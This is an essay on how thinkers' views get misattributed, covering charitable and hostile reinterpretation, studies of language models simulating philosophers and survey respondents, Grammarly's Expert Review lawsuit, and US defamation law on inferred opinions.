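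Rorty took the history of science as his model. We can say that Columbus discovered America, although he thought he had reached Asia. Rorty thought we can likewise say that Plato "really" believed all words are names. By this he meant that Plato would have had to fall back on that unstated premise in an imagined argument with a modern philosopher. Rorty granted that Plato meant nothing of the kind in Skinner's sense. Such a reconstruction describes what a thinker's views commit him to, but the word "really" makes it sound like something he believed.

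The two jobs are hard to keep entirely apart. *The Two Contexts View* (Melamedoff, 2025) gives the example of Benedict Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher who thought that a mind and its body are one thing conceived in two ways. Twentieth-century philosophers developed several views of this general kind, including that mental states are brain states and that mind and matter both consist of something neutral. A historian may well conclude that Spinoza held none of these views, but to explain how his differed, she has to consider them, "if only to discard them".

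### Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke

Kripke labelled his reconstruction of the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) with unusual care in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He asks the reader to imagine never having added a number as large as 57, then working out 68 + 57 and getting 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" the reader has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. If so, the answer that fits the reader's past meaning is 5.

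Your earlier sums can't refute the sceptic, because they fit both operations. A rule you once gave yourself, such as "count the two heaps together", can't refute him either, because he can reinterpret "count" in the same way. He concludes that no fact about you makes it true that you meant plus. Kripke then drew from Wittgenstein a reply that accepts this conclusion. According to the reply, we are entitled to say that a person means addition if their answers agree with the community's, and we need no further fact to back the statement.

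Kripke warned his readers that he was expounding "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke", rather than Wittgenstein's argument or his own. He added that Wittgenstein would probably not have approved of many of his formulations. Philosophers later took to calling the argument's author "Kripkenstein". Wittgenstein did write that a rule could not determine any course of action, because one can make every course of action agree with it. But he called this a misunderstanding in his next paragraph, so Kripke was wise to warn his readers. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker, among other critics, objected that Kripke had credited Wittgenstein with a paradox that Wittgenstein was trying to dissolve.

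Because of Kripke's warning, whether the argument is sound and whether Wittgenstein held it are separate questions. But Kripke gave the warning near the start of the book, and he later writes without qualification of what "Wittgenstein holds". Anyone who quotes one of those later sentences, or a model that has learned from such quotations, passes on the attribution without the warning.

### The domestication of Spinoza

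An interpreter can also misreport a thinker by refusing to believe that he meant what he wrote. Melamed (2013) describes how this happens in *Charitable Interpretations and the Political Domestication of Spinoza*. When a past philosopher we admire as a great mind says something we find unacceptable, we can't believe he was so foolish, so we attribute a different claim to him, occasionally the opposite one.

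Spinoza called particular things, such as a stone or a person, "modes" of the one substance. In 1984 the philosopher Jonathan Bennett declined to read modes as *tropes*, which are single instances of a property, such as the redness of one apple, because he said tropes "are nonsense". By 2001 he had decided that tropes were "just fine", and he argued that Spinoza's modes were tropes. Melamed admires the change of mind but asks how it could have altered the views in a text from 1677. Readings of this kind assume that we have an agreed standard of good philosophy and that the philosopher meant whatever meets it, as LSE's *How Should We Interpret Dead Philosophers?* points out, but Bennett's own standard changed during his career.

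Jonathan Schaffer gave the same treatment to a line of philosophers, including Spinoza and Hegel, who seem to have held that only one thing exists. Where the texts allow it, he prefers a milder reading, on which the universe is the only *basic* thing and your hands exist but depend on it. He defends this reading "on the grounds of interpretive charity". Melamed objects that for Schaffer the whole comes before its parts, while Spinoza repeatedly argued that parts come before wholes.

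Edwin Curley and Gregory Walski wrote that we should not attribute "tremendously implausible" views to great dead philosophers without pretty strong textual evidence. Melamed answers that nobody should attribute *any* view to *anyone* without it. I think this is his best point, because the error is accepting weaker evidence for views that the interpreter happens to like.

Melamed also thinks that charitable readings remove what is most useful in past philosophers. We can get plausible modern views from living philosophers, so a past philosopher helps us most when he argues well for something we believe is false, because this makes us examine beliefs we have never questioned. Rebecca Goldstein, for example, presents Spinoza as insisting on the separation of church and state. But Melamed quotes Spinoza proposing a national religion with magnificent temples, in which only patricians or senators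 may perform the chief rites, while other faiths must keep their houses of worship small and scattered. A reader who knows Spinoza only through Goldstein never has to answer his argument for state control of religion.

In *Against Charity in the History of Philosophy* (2017), the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposed a "Principle of Anti-Charity", which favours the weirdest reading when a text allows several. He argued that philosophy is hard, and that philosophers contradict themselves and miss obvious consequences. Some, such as the ancient Chinese thinker Zhuangzi, may not have wanted a stable view. But Schwitzgebel did not allow readers to turn an author's "P" into "not P".

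The replies Schwitzgebel received also bear on Melamed's objection. Ralph Wedgwood distinguished reading a text so that it comes out true by our standards from reading it as the most rational thing for its author to have written in the circumstances. Peter Adamson, whose rules for historians had prompted the essay, suggested reading philosophers as following the norms they would themselves have recognised. Neither rule would have us read Spinoza as a modern liberal. Roman Altshuler added that a text can't challenge our beliefs unless we find much of it reasonable, and Schwitzgebel conceded the point.

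Melamed needs some charity of this sort himself. He is looking for past views that differ from ours and are well argued, and a reader can't tell whether a view is well argued without trying to find the most sensible reading of the argument. He openly allows charity in one case, when an author contradicts himself within a single text. Even then, he wants the interpreter to consider first whether the author contradicted himself on purpose, changed his mind while writing or never made up his mind.

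Sam Rickless pointed out to Schwitzgebel that Hume classed pity and malice as indirect passions, and grief and joy as direct ones, but also called pity a kind of grief and malice a kind of joy. Hume did not want to contradict himself, so an interpreter has a reason to look for a reading that removes the conflict. Schwitzgebel thought it might be just as reasonable to conclude that Hume made a mistake. Either way, a chatbot that resolved the conflict without saying so would hide the problem from its reader.

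### Straw, weak, hollow and iron men

Unlike a charitable reader, a hostile critic distorts an opponent's position and attacks the distorted version, called a *straw man*, instead of the real one. In an example from *Don't Feed The Trolls*, Philo reports that many people want the American Philosophical Association to amend its job interviews, which are expensive and stressful. Sophia replies that completely abandoning the system would be undesirable. Briggs's prosecutors did much the same when they changed "influenced" to "determine".

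In 2006 Robert Talisse and Aikin added the *weak man*, in which a critic reports a real argument accurately but picks the worst one available and treats it as the whole case. A supporter of local food might argue that it needs less petroleum-based fertiliser, travels a shorter distance and keeps local farms in business. Her critic shows that the fuel savings from transport are tiny and calls the movement ludicrous. He may be right about the fuel, but he has not addressed her other reasons. Critics can do the same with people, as some writers did when they treated the suspect in the attack on Altman's home as representative of everyone who fears AI.

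Aikin and Casey's term *hollow man* describes an argument in which the critic invents a silly position and assigns it to nobody in particular. The columnist Peggy Noonan wrote in 2012 that "some left-wing men" think their support for abortion rights entitles them to insult women in public life, but she named no one who thought so. A chatbot that writes "some critics argue" and cannot name a critic may be doing the same thing.

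For Aikin and Casey, a distortion is a fallacy when someone uses it to end the discussion early and make the opponent look unworthy of a reply. A music teacher who compares her pupil's playing to a tortured cat commits no fallacy, because she is exaggerating for a good purpose. A report of someone's views needs a stricter standard, because its reader will take a distortion for fact even if the writer wasn't trying to win an argument. Aikin and Casey (2017) observe in *Straw man* that only someone who knows the correct representation can detect a misrepresentation, and people who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar thinker usually don't know it.

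Aikin and Casey also describe an *iron man*, an unduly improved version of somebody's argument. In January 2012 the television interviewer Lesley Stahl asked Eric Cantor, a Republican leader in the House of Representatives, how his party's view that taxes should never rise fit with Ronald Reagan's having raised them during a recession. Cantor denied that Reagan had. Stahl was right, but a blogger defended Cantor by arguing that tax rates were much lower at the end of Reagan's presidency than at the start, and accused her of dishonesty. That claim was easier to defend than Cantor's, but he hadn't made it. Presenting it as his made Stahl's accurate question look mistaken, so the generous account of Cantor misrepresented her as well.

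### Steelmanning and the ideological Turing test

*Steelmanning* means building the strongest case for a view one opposes. It is honest as long as the person doing it takes responsibility for the improvements. In *we are all critical theorists now*, Nate Oman describes an objection that restating opponents' arguments at their most persuasive gives those opponents too much legitimacy. He counters with the example of a Black scholar who read segregationists closely and learned from their insistence that segregation was "a way of life", a phrase that described how the regime worked better than the formal legal picture did. But the scholar learned this from the segregationists' own account, and an improved version might have left it out.

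The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a test of accuracy instead. In 2011 his fellow economist Paul Krugman claimed that liberals could explain conservative views correctly while conservatives could not do the same for liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, responded with a test modelled on Alan Turing's test for machines, which a computer passes if a questioner can't tell its typed answers from a person's. Caplan would join five liberal social scientists in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on which one wasn't a liberal. Krugman would take the same test among libertarians. Caplan called this the *ideological Turing test*, and some AI developers have since borrowed the idea for their models' political answers.

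Young-earth creationism illustrates how passing Caplan's test differs from steelmanning. A philosopher who steelmans creationism might argue that science can't explain why there is a universe at all, and that religion addresses the question. Many creationists would find this beside the point. To pass Caplan's test, the philosopher would have to argue that God made the world in six days a few thousand years ago, and that the usual methods of dating rocks are unreliable. A good imitator includes the beliefs that outsiders find least attractive, and the weaker arguments if adherents rely on them.

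Caplan's test is the better guide for reporting what people believe, but it has limits. An impostor may pass by picking up the group's jargon, and a dead thinker can't judge the imitation. The test also measures what people endorse and ignores what their views commit them to. Before Russell's letter, for example, Frege would have rejected an accurate account of what his axioms implied.

### A conclusion that Spinoza accepted

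Steelmanning and charitable reading can both misrepresent a thinker by making his views more acceptable than they were. If he accepted a repugnant conclusion, an interpreter who removes it misattributes a view to him, just as one who invents a repugnant conclusion does.

Spinoza did this kind of damage to his own reputation at the end of his *Political Treatise*, which he left unfinished when he died. Melamed quotes his statement that women "do not, by nature, have equal right with men". The statement was deliberate. Spinoza asked whether women are under men's authority by nature or only by custom, and he granted that if custom were the only reason, nothing would justify excluding them from government. But he reasoned that if women were naturally men's equals in strength of mind, some nation would have had both sexes ruling together, or women ruling men, and he believed that none had.

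The historian Jonathan Israel traces modern values, including racial and sexual equality, to what he calls the Radical Enlightenment, with Spinoza's school at its source. Melamed reads him as crediting Spinoza personally with all of these values, though the passages Melamed cites concern democracy, egalitarianism and toleration. Even if Israel never meant to describe Spinoza's own view of women, someone who knew Spinoza only as the source of these values would wrongly expect him to favour equality between the sexes.

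An admirer can build a good argument for equality from what Spinoza wrote. Men would also have ruled everywhere if they had kept women from education and office, so the historical record doesn't show that women are naturally inferior. If the admirer replaces Spinoza's premise about nature with "women are subject to men only by custom", Spinoza's own concession implies that nothing justifies excluding women. The argument is a strong criticism of Spinoza, but he considered the new premise and rejected it, so the conclusion is the admirer's view.

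The same mistake is possible with living philosophers. In 2002, Tännsjö published "Why We Ought to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion". A chatbot that presented him as rejecting the conclusion, on the ground that no sensible philosopher could accept it, would contradict a view he has defended in print.

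## How well models predict what a person would say

Tännsjö's acceptance of the Repugnant Conclusion is easy to check because he published it. Users also ask what a thinker would say about a question the thinker never addressed, or ask a chatbot to reply in the thinker's voice. Nobody can look up the right answer, so the reply's accuracy depends on how well the model predicts people. Researchers have tested such predictions for a famous philosopher, politicians and thousands of survey respondents.

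### How to make a simulation

The simplest method is to give the model an instruction such as "Answer as Daniel Dennett would". Dennett (1942–2024) was an American philosopher who wrote about consciousness, free will and religion. The instruction doesn't retrain the model, so the answer depends on what the training text included by and about Dennett.

A user can also put the person's writings, or an interview with them, into the prompt. The model can then draw on the person's own words, and a reader can compare the answer with the text. But a user or a search program has to choose the passages, and if none of them covers the question, the model answers as it would have without them.

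The third method is *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a chosen set of texts. Training on an author's work adjusts the model's parameters so that it can write like the author without any passages in the prompt. However, its answers don't show which page a claim came from, or whether it came from any page.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compared several such methods on ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five general types of people from past eras. With a detailed prompt, the model Llama 3.3 70B stayed in character every time the researchers asked for its name, birthplace or occupation. On open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, its answers scored only 59 out of 100 for staying in character. Fine-tuning raised the score to 87. However, one AI model wrote the 300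 sample answers used to train each character and another did the scoring, so a score of 87 doesn't show that Darwin would have agreed with the answers.

The researchers also tested how firmly the characters held their opinions. They inserted a common belief of the period into the model's side of the conversation, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves, and then objected that many experts disagree. The fine-tuned model maintained the claim only 14 percent of the time. More elaborate training, based on a written description of each character's voice and worldview, raised this to 62 percent. A user who argues with a simulated philosopher may therefore win quickly and conclude, wrongly, that the real philosopher had no reply.

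A convincing style is poor evidence that a model has an author's views right, partly because style is easier to learn. An author's favourite phrases and rhythms appear on nearly every page, so the training text contains thousands of examples. But the author may discuss a question such as whether chimpanzees suffer on only a few pages, with qualifications, and may change position later. A model can also match the style while reversing the view, because deleting "not" from a sentence barely changes how it sounds.

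### The Dennett experiment

*Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) reports the best-known test on a named philosopher. In March 2022, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, on 15 of Daniel Dennett's books and 269 of his articles. Dennett provided the texts and wrote short answers to ten questions on topics such as the self, God and free will. The researchers then asked the model the same questions in an interview format and kept four answers to each. They discarded answers that were too short, one that described Dennett from the outside and one that might have given offence, but did not select any for quality.

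Schwitzgebel and colleagues recruited 425 people to pick the human answer out of each set of five answers. The ordinary participants, most of whom had never heard of Dennett, looked for the answer of "an actual human philosopher", while the others looked for Dennett's.

| Group | People | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% |
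| Ordinary participants | 98 | 24% |
| Guessing at random | – | 20% |

The researchers had expected the experts to get at least 80 percent right, but they averaged 51 percent. Even that probably overstates how well they recognised Dennett's thought. They did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with 80 and 76 percent correct. Dennett called the two men "Dave" and "Jerry", while the model almost always used surnames, and some participants noticed. On the other eight questions the experts averaged 44 percent.

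On two questions, more experts chose one of the machine's answers than chose Dennett's. One was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines "don't have beliefs because they aren't able to act on them". Five experts chose this answer, while eleven chose the machine's claim that robots could have beliefs and desires, and "that some of the robots we've built already do".

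The machine's answer contradicts Dennett's and fooled the experts, but it was arguably closer to his published view than his own brief reply was. Dennett was famous for the *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. His early work on it seemed to invite a generous attitude toward machines. He later told the researchers he wished he had added a sentence to his reply, since he did insist that chess computers are very limited agents whose behaviour we can predict by attributing beliefs to them. A prediction can therefore be wrong about what someone would say and still be a fair report of their position, and the reverse can happen too.

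The other question was about free will. Dennett answered that anyone who can ask for reasons and weigh them has it, and joked that we would have to institutionalise a person who lost that ability. Only eight experts chose this answer, while eleven chose a machine answer that called the question "huge and complex" and mentioned different types of freedom. Philosophers who think, as Dennett did, that free will is compatible with physical causes determining everything we do commonly begin this way. The machine answer has so little content that it could hardly misrepresent him. A third answer was easier to recognise as machine-written, because it described his 2003 book *Freedom Evolves* as coming out next year.

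Some machine answers were wrong about Dennett's views. One said that chimpanzees are very unlikely to suffer and compared treating them humanely to treating a stone well. Another called consciousness "one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe". On a five-point scale, the experts rated each answer 1.2 for how much it sounded like Dennett. The ordinary participants rated how much each answer sounded like a real philosopher. They had no way of knowing that the consciousness answer was wrong about Dennett, and they gave it 3.6, above their average of 3.1 for his own answers.

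Schwitzgebel and colleagues also checked whether the model was copying. They found 21 strings of six or more words that matched Dennett's works, nearly all of them stock phrases such as "there is no such thing as". Dennett's own answers overlapped less with his books, even allowing for length. The researchers suggested that the model might be a "supernormal" Dennett, more prone to his favourite phrases than he was. Style is therefore a misleading test, since an imitation can have more of a thinker's style than the thinker's own answers do.

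The 51 percent figure measures how well experts could tell Dennett's answers from the imitations, not how accurate the imitations were. An expert could pick out Dennett's answer without judging the other four false, and a wrong pick might still be a true statement of his views. The experts' ratings, which come closer to measuring accuracy, averaged 3.7 for Dennett's answers and 2.3 for the model's, where 2 meant "a little like what Dennett might say". The researchers concluded that the model did not reliably represent his views and that some of its answers were far from anything he would endorse.

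Specialists in the experiment, most of whom had read more than a thousand pages of Dennett, often could not tell whether he had written a given paragraph. The experiment covered only one philosopher and one early model, GPT-3, so it can't show how often a present-day chatbot gets a thinker wrong. Current models write better and can often look up the text in question.

### Copies of individual people

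A simulation of a living survey respondent is easier to check. Researchers call a simulation built from detailed information about one person a *digital twin*. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a model. The model then predicted each person's answers to a long national survey, and about 69 percent of its predictions matched.

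When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only about 81 percent of their own earlier answers. The researchers divided the twins' 69 percent by this 81 percent and reported that the twins were 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves. People's inconsistency limits how accurately any simulation can predict their answers. This applies to philosophers too. Dennett, for example, wanted to amend his answer about robots within months.

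*Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found much less encouraging results. The researchers built digital twins of people from their earlier answers to about 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The detailed information helped predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve predictions of a particular person's exact answer.

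Much of the difference comes from how the two teams scored the twins. If 70 percent of people answer yes to a question, a program that answers yes for everyone is right 70 percent of the time, even though it can't tell people apart. A correlation gives no credit for this. The correlation is therefore more relevant to anyone who wants to know what a particular thinker would say, rather than what most people would. Peng and colleagues also found that twins were more accurate for people with moderate political views. If this holds outside politics, thinkers with unusual opinions will be among the hardest to predict.

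Politicians are relatively easy to predict because they have parties and voting records. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) asked models to predict how members of the European Parliament voted, using short descriptions of each member. The predictions scored about 0.79 on a measure where 1 is perfect. That is a good score, but members usually vote with their political group, so knowing the group is enough to predict most votes. A vote is also a choice between a few options and reveals little about the reasons for it, whereas people asking about a philosopher usually want to know the reasons.

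### Starting points and changes of mind

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict how a person responds to arguments. They asked 391 people in Britain how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, with statements about universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. The participants then read three Reddit comments on each topic and rated the statements again. The researchers had six models try to reproduce each person's answers from a description of their demographics, personality traits and familiarity with the topic.

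When the models had to guess the initial opinions from the description alone, all six failed to reproduce the pattern of people's answers, giving too few strong opinions. Their predictions of the second answers, which were based on these guesses, were also wrong.

The models did better when the researchers supplied each person's real first answer, and five of the six then showed no systematic lean. But a model with no lean can still be wrong about nearly everyone if its errors cancel out. GPT-5 Mini had almost no lean, with an average difference of 0.01 points, but its typical error was 0.82 points. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was off by 0.64 points on average. Since people often stuck to their first answer, a program that copied it would also have been right much of the time.

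The models also mispredicted how people's opinions would change. Real participants kept their original opinion more often than simulated ones, but tended to move further when they did change. The simulated participants made many small shifts, usually by a single point. The models' rankings of which comments people would find convincing were almost uncorrelated with the participants' own rankings, with all correlations between −0.04 and 0.02.

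The last result matters for derived claims because a user who asks what Dennett would say about a new argument is asking which considerations would persuade him. Pohl and colleagues found no sign that the models could identify what would persuade ordinary Reddit readers. Dennett left a long record of which arguments persuaded him and why. That should help, but the study gives no reason to assume that a model can extend such a record to a new case.

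It also gives a reason to distrust long conversations with simulated people. In many social-media simulations, each round starts from the opinions the models produced in the round before. The researchers warn of "simulation drift", in which simulated people move steadily away from any real starting point. An invented remark in a simulated philosopher's second answer could cause the same drift if the model treats it as his settled view in the tenth.

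When the researchers removed demographics and personality from the descriptions for three of the models, the predictions did not get consistently better or worse. Earlier studies that Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) review in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* suggest that a person's opinions on related questions are more useful. In one of them, by Hwang and colleagues, the three past opinions closest to the new question worked as well as a much longer list that combined demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions. In another, on tasks with objectively right answers, irrelevant details such as names and favourite colours lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points. A description such as "a utilitarian born in Sweden" is therefore unlikely to be enough, and a prompt for a simulated thinker should include what they wrote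 on related topics.

The newest of the six models, Claude Opus 4.6, dates from February 2026, and companies have released more capable models since. Those may predict people better, because larger models within a family usually made smaller errors. But Gemini 3 Flash, a lightweight model, did at least as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and much better than GPT-5.2, so a model's general ability doesn't reliably indicate how well it predicts people.

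### Bland individuals and exaggerated groups

All six models in the British study overused the middle of the scale to some degree. This habit would badly misrepresent many of the thinkers people ask about, who are often famous for strong opinions. For example, a model might describe Tännsjö as undecided about the Repugnant Conclusion, which he accepts.

Some of the studies that Pohl and colleagues compare with their own found that models exaggerate human responses. In one, models made more extreme moral judgments than people did, and those judgments clustered around a few values. In another, models reproduced the results of psychology and management experiments, but with larger effects than in the human participants.

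Both tendencies may come partly from models giving the safest single answer. Suppose 70 percent of a movement's members favour a ban and 30 percent oppose it. If a model answers for each member separately and always picks the most likely reply, its answers will show every member favouring the ban, and the movement will look more united and more extreme than it is. If instead half the members rate a policy 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5, a model that avoids answers far from any member's rating may answer 3, an opinion no member holds.

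Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) studied this loss of variety in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. When the models answered as members of a group, their answers varied less than those of real members. For some groups, the models' answers also resembled outsiders' guesses about the group more than members' own answers. The researchers think this is partly because people seldom state their identity when they write, so much of the training text that mentions a group comes from outsiders. Hume's commentators create a milder version of this problem, because a model also learns about Hume from what they wrote.

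*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) combines 20 datasets of human answers to test how well models predict the way a group's answers divide among the options. The best model scored about 41 on a scale where 0 is no better than assuming an even split and 100 is a perfect prediction. Larger models did better, but giving a model more time to reason did not help. The extra training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant improved predictions when most people agreed, but worsened them when people were divided.

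Fröhling and colleagues explain that assistants learn to concentrate on one best response, which tends to be the majority's. That may be adequate if a user asks what most environmentalists think about coal, but it is much less useful for predicting what an environmentalist who disagrees with the others about nuclear power would say.

### Grammarly's Expert Review

In August 2025 the writing-software company Grammarly began selling simulated advice under real people's names. Subscribers paying about $12 a month could submit a draft to a feature named Expert Review. It displayed the words "Applying ideas from" with a person's name, and placed short comments under that name beside the text. The people named included the novelist Stephen King, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the late astronomer Carl Sagan, and many journalists and less famous academics. None of them appears to have given permission,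 according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics' identities* (2026).

Casey Newton's article *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will* describes a test of the tool on a colleague's report about a protest. Under the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos, the tool suggested opening with sensory details such as "chalk dust in the air". It described the suggestion as "inspired by" Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood*, which uses vivid detail to draw readers in. The suggestion is a derived claim with a missing premise, because a writer who uses vivid detail in a book about fraud may not think a news report on a protest should open the same way.

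The tool also attributed advice to Kara Swisher, another technology journalist, who has often advised Newton on his work. Newton found the advice nothing like her blunt suggestions, and when he sent her a screenshot, she called the company "information and identity thieves". The company stated some way down a support page that the names implied no affiliation or endorsement, but the comments carried no such warning.

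These are the reactions of a few annoyed people to a handful of comments, and nobody has published a systematic comparison of the advice with what the named experts would have said. The complaints do fit the research on blandness. Carreyrou's name made an ordinary suggestion look authoritative, and Newton's main objection to the advice was that anyone could have given it.

Newton's article appeared on 9 March 2026. At first the company, which had renamed itself Superhuman, offered to let experts opt out by email. On 11 March it withdrew the feature. Its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, acknowledged "valid critical feedback" from experts concerned that the tool "misrepresented their voices".

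Later that day the investigative journalist Julia Angwin sued the company in federal court in New York. She had learned from Newton's article that the tool used her name. Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* quotes an article she wrote, in which she called the product "a deepfake of my mind". Gizmodo's *Grammarly Allegedly 'Misappropriated' Names of Journalists, Says Class Action Suit* reports that she told Wired the tool was making people's writing worse.

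Angwin's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company drew conclusions from her published work about what advice she would give, and left users thinking that she had given advice she "may disagree with entirely". A user who got a bad grade after following that advice might blame her.

But her legal claims rest mainly on the lack of consent. She invokes the *right of publicity*, a person's right to control the commercial use of their name and identity. According to the complaint, California's common law requires Angwin to show that the company used her identity to its own advantage, without her consent, and injured her. She also relies on a California statute against using people's names in products or advertising without permission, and on a New York law that requires written consent. Finally, she alleges *unjust enrichment* because the company profited from the names and paid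 the experts nothing.

None of these claims depends on the advice being wrong. If Expert Review had predicted Angwin's comments perfectly, the company would still have sold her name without asking. A chatbot that misstates her views in an ordinary answer, without using her name to sell anything, would more naturally raise questions of defamation or false attribution. Newton notes that most chatbots will edit a draft "the way Casey Newton would". He thinks Grammarly behaved somewhat worse, because it chose the names itself and charged for them, but he admits that the difference is smaller than he would like.

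The philosopher John Kaag, who told Times Higher Education that the tool implied an endorsement its experts never gave, has tried another approach. He recorded 30 hours of commentary on Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* for a company named Rebind. Readers who discuss the book with the resulting chatbot get passages of his commentary word for word, under his name and with his agreement by contract. He has an interest in promoting this method, but it avoids the problem of prediction because everything quoted under his name is something he said. It also can't answer questions his recordings don't cover.

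Angwin wants to represent everyone in the United States whose name the tool used without consent, which she says is at least hundreds of people. Mehrotra apologised for the feature but said the legal claims "are without merit" and the company would fight them. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) lists John G. Koeltl as the judge. As of June 2026, Law360 had published only one report on the case, covering the March filing.

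## Defamation and false attribution in law

Julia Angwin sued over the use of her name. A complaint that a chatbot misstated someone's views would usually depend instead on whether the answer is *defamatory*, which roughly means false and damaging to a person's reputation. American judges have spent decades working out how far a critic may go in drawing conclusions from someone else's words, mostly in cases about newspapers, magazines and books.

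### Three sentences about one philosopher

Each American state has its own defamation law, but the outlines are similar. In the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a suit over chatbot statements, Judge Meghan Adams listed five elements. The statement must be defamatory and refer to the plaintiff, the defendant must publish it to a third party, the third party must understand that it is defamatory, and the plaintiff must suffer injury. A defendant publishes a statement by communicating it to at least one person other than the plaintiff, so a single chatbot user is enough.

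The US First Amendment's protection of free speech adds further requirements. In most cases relevant here, the plaintiff has to prove that the statement is false. Public figures must also prove *actual malice*, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant acted out of spite. Private individuals usually need to prove only carelessness.

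Suppose Nora Feldt, an invented American philosopher, trains judges. In her book she argues that a punishment is right whenever it prevents more harm than it causes. She adds that courts should never knowingly convict an innocent person, because the public would stop trusting them. Three readers write about her:

1. "Feldt said that judges should convict innocent people to prevent riots."
2. "Feldt's view implies that convicting an innocent person would be right if it prevented enough harm."
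3. "Feldt secretly believes that judges should convict innocent people."

All three sentences name her, and she could lose her job training judges because of any of them. They differ in whether anyone could prove them false and in what the writer must have known.

Anyone can check the first sentence against the book, which contradicts it. If the writer had read the passage about innocent people, he knew his sentence was false, and Feldt could win even as a public figure.

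The second sentence makes clear that its claim is inferred from Feldt's principle. Feldt might object that it leaves out the loss of public trust, which in her view would always do more harm than a riot. But her principle is in print and the inference is short, so readers can judge whether it holds. A court would very probably treat the sentence as opinion.

The third is the hardest to classify. It looks like speculation because nobody can inspect Feldt's mind. But "secretly" also suggests that the writer knows something that isn't in the book, perhaps a remark Feldt made in private, and whether Feldt made that remark is a question of fact.

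### A Marxist professor's intentions

In March 1978 a search committee nominated Bertell Ollman, a Marxist political scientist at New York University, to head a department at the University of Maryland. The columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak wrote that the debate over him had missed the main question, which was about "not Ollman's beliefs, but his intentions". They quoted an article in which he said that a correct understanding of Marxism leads automatically to its acceptance, and that the task before the revolution was "to make more revolutionaries". They concluded from such passages that his writings "avow his desire to use the classroom as an instrument" for preparing the revolution.

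In a letter to the Washington Post, Ollman denied that he indoctrinated his students and put the quotations back in what he considered their context. He then sued for libel, which is defamation in writing, and lost by a vote of six to five in the D.C. Circuit's *Ollman v. Evans* (1984). The U.S. Supreme Court declined to review the case (*Ollman v. Evans*, 1985).

Judge Kenneth Starr, who wrote the lead opinion, used four factors to separate fact from opinion: how precise the words are, whether anyone could verify them, the text around them, and the kind of publication. He thought the sentence about the classroom was too vague to prove or disprove, because people disagree about when teaching ideas becomes misusing a class. He added that readers of criticism know the critic is interpreting and that the author may disagree. Courts had therefore been wary of finding such comments defamatory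 unless the critic misquoted the author, put words into the author's mouth or otherwise clearly went beyond interpretation.

The columnists came close to attributing to Ollman a statement he had not made, since to *avow* an aim is to declare it openly. One of their quotations, about a course whose purpose is "to convert students to socialism", described how Ollman expected his results to look to other people. Starr replied that shortened quotations are commonplace in brief summaries and that, however irritating, they should not be remedied by a libel suit. He was deciding whether Ollman could sue, not whether the column was fair. Hume, in 1745, separated a man's "avowed" opinions from other people's inferences. By that standard, Evans and Novak should have written that the articles *suggested* this aim to them.

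The columnists had a stronger defense because their column ran on an opinion page, where readers expect strong claims and abbreviated evidence. The column also quoted an unnamed professor as saying that Ollman had "no status within the profession". Starr called this the most troublesome statement in the column, and said the same words would be "quite another matter" in a news story or in an academic publication that rated scholars. Judge Robert Bork, who voted with him, admitted that in ordinary usage a claim about someone's reputation is a claim of fact.

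Starr's reasoning suggests that a chatbot may get less latitude than Evans and Novak did. People often consult a chatbot about a thinker as they would an encyclopedia, and nothing on the screen marks the answer as opinion the way a newspaper's opinion page does for a column.

### Opinions that rest on facts

Six years later, the Supreme Court ruled in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal Co.* (1990) that calling a statement an opinion does not protect it. Michael Milkovich, a high-school wrestling coach in Ohio, had testified at a hearing about a fight at a match. A local sports columnist then wrote that anyone who had been at the match "knows in his heart" that Milkovich lied. The Court let Milkovich's suit go ahead, even though the accusation appeared in an opinion column, because a jury could compare his testimony with other evidence and decide whether he had lied under oath.

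Chief Justice William Rehnquist illustrated the rule with two examples. "In my opinion John Jones is a liar" implies that the speaker knows of facts that show Jones lied, so Jones may be able to sue. But a speaker can safely say that, in his opinion, Mayor Jones shows his ignorance by accepting the teachings of Marx and Lenin, because nobody can prove that accepting them shows ignorance. Rehnquist did not discuss a mayor who does not accept those teachings, and who might say that the sentence both insults him and makes a false factual claim about what he believes.

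A later opinion from the D.C. Courts still quotes Starr's account of what readers expect from columnists. It adds that the Constitution does not protect opinions that assert provably false and defamatory facts.

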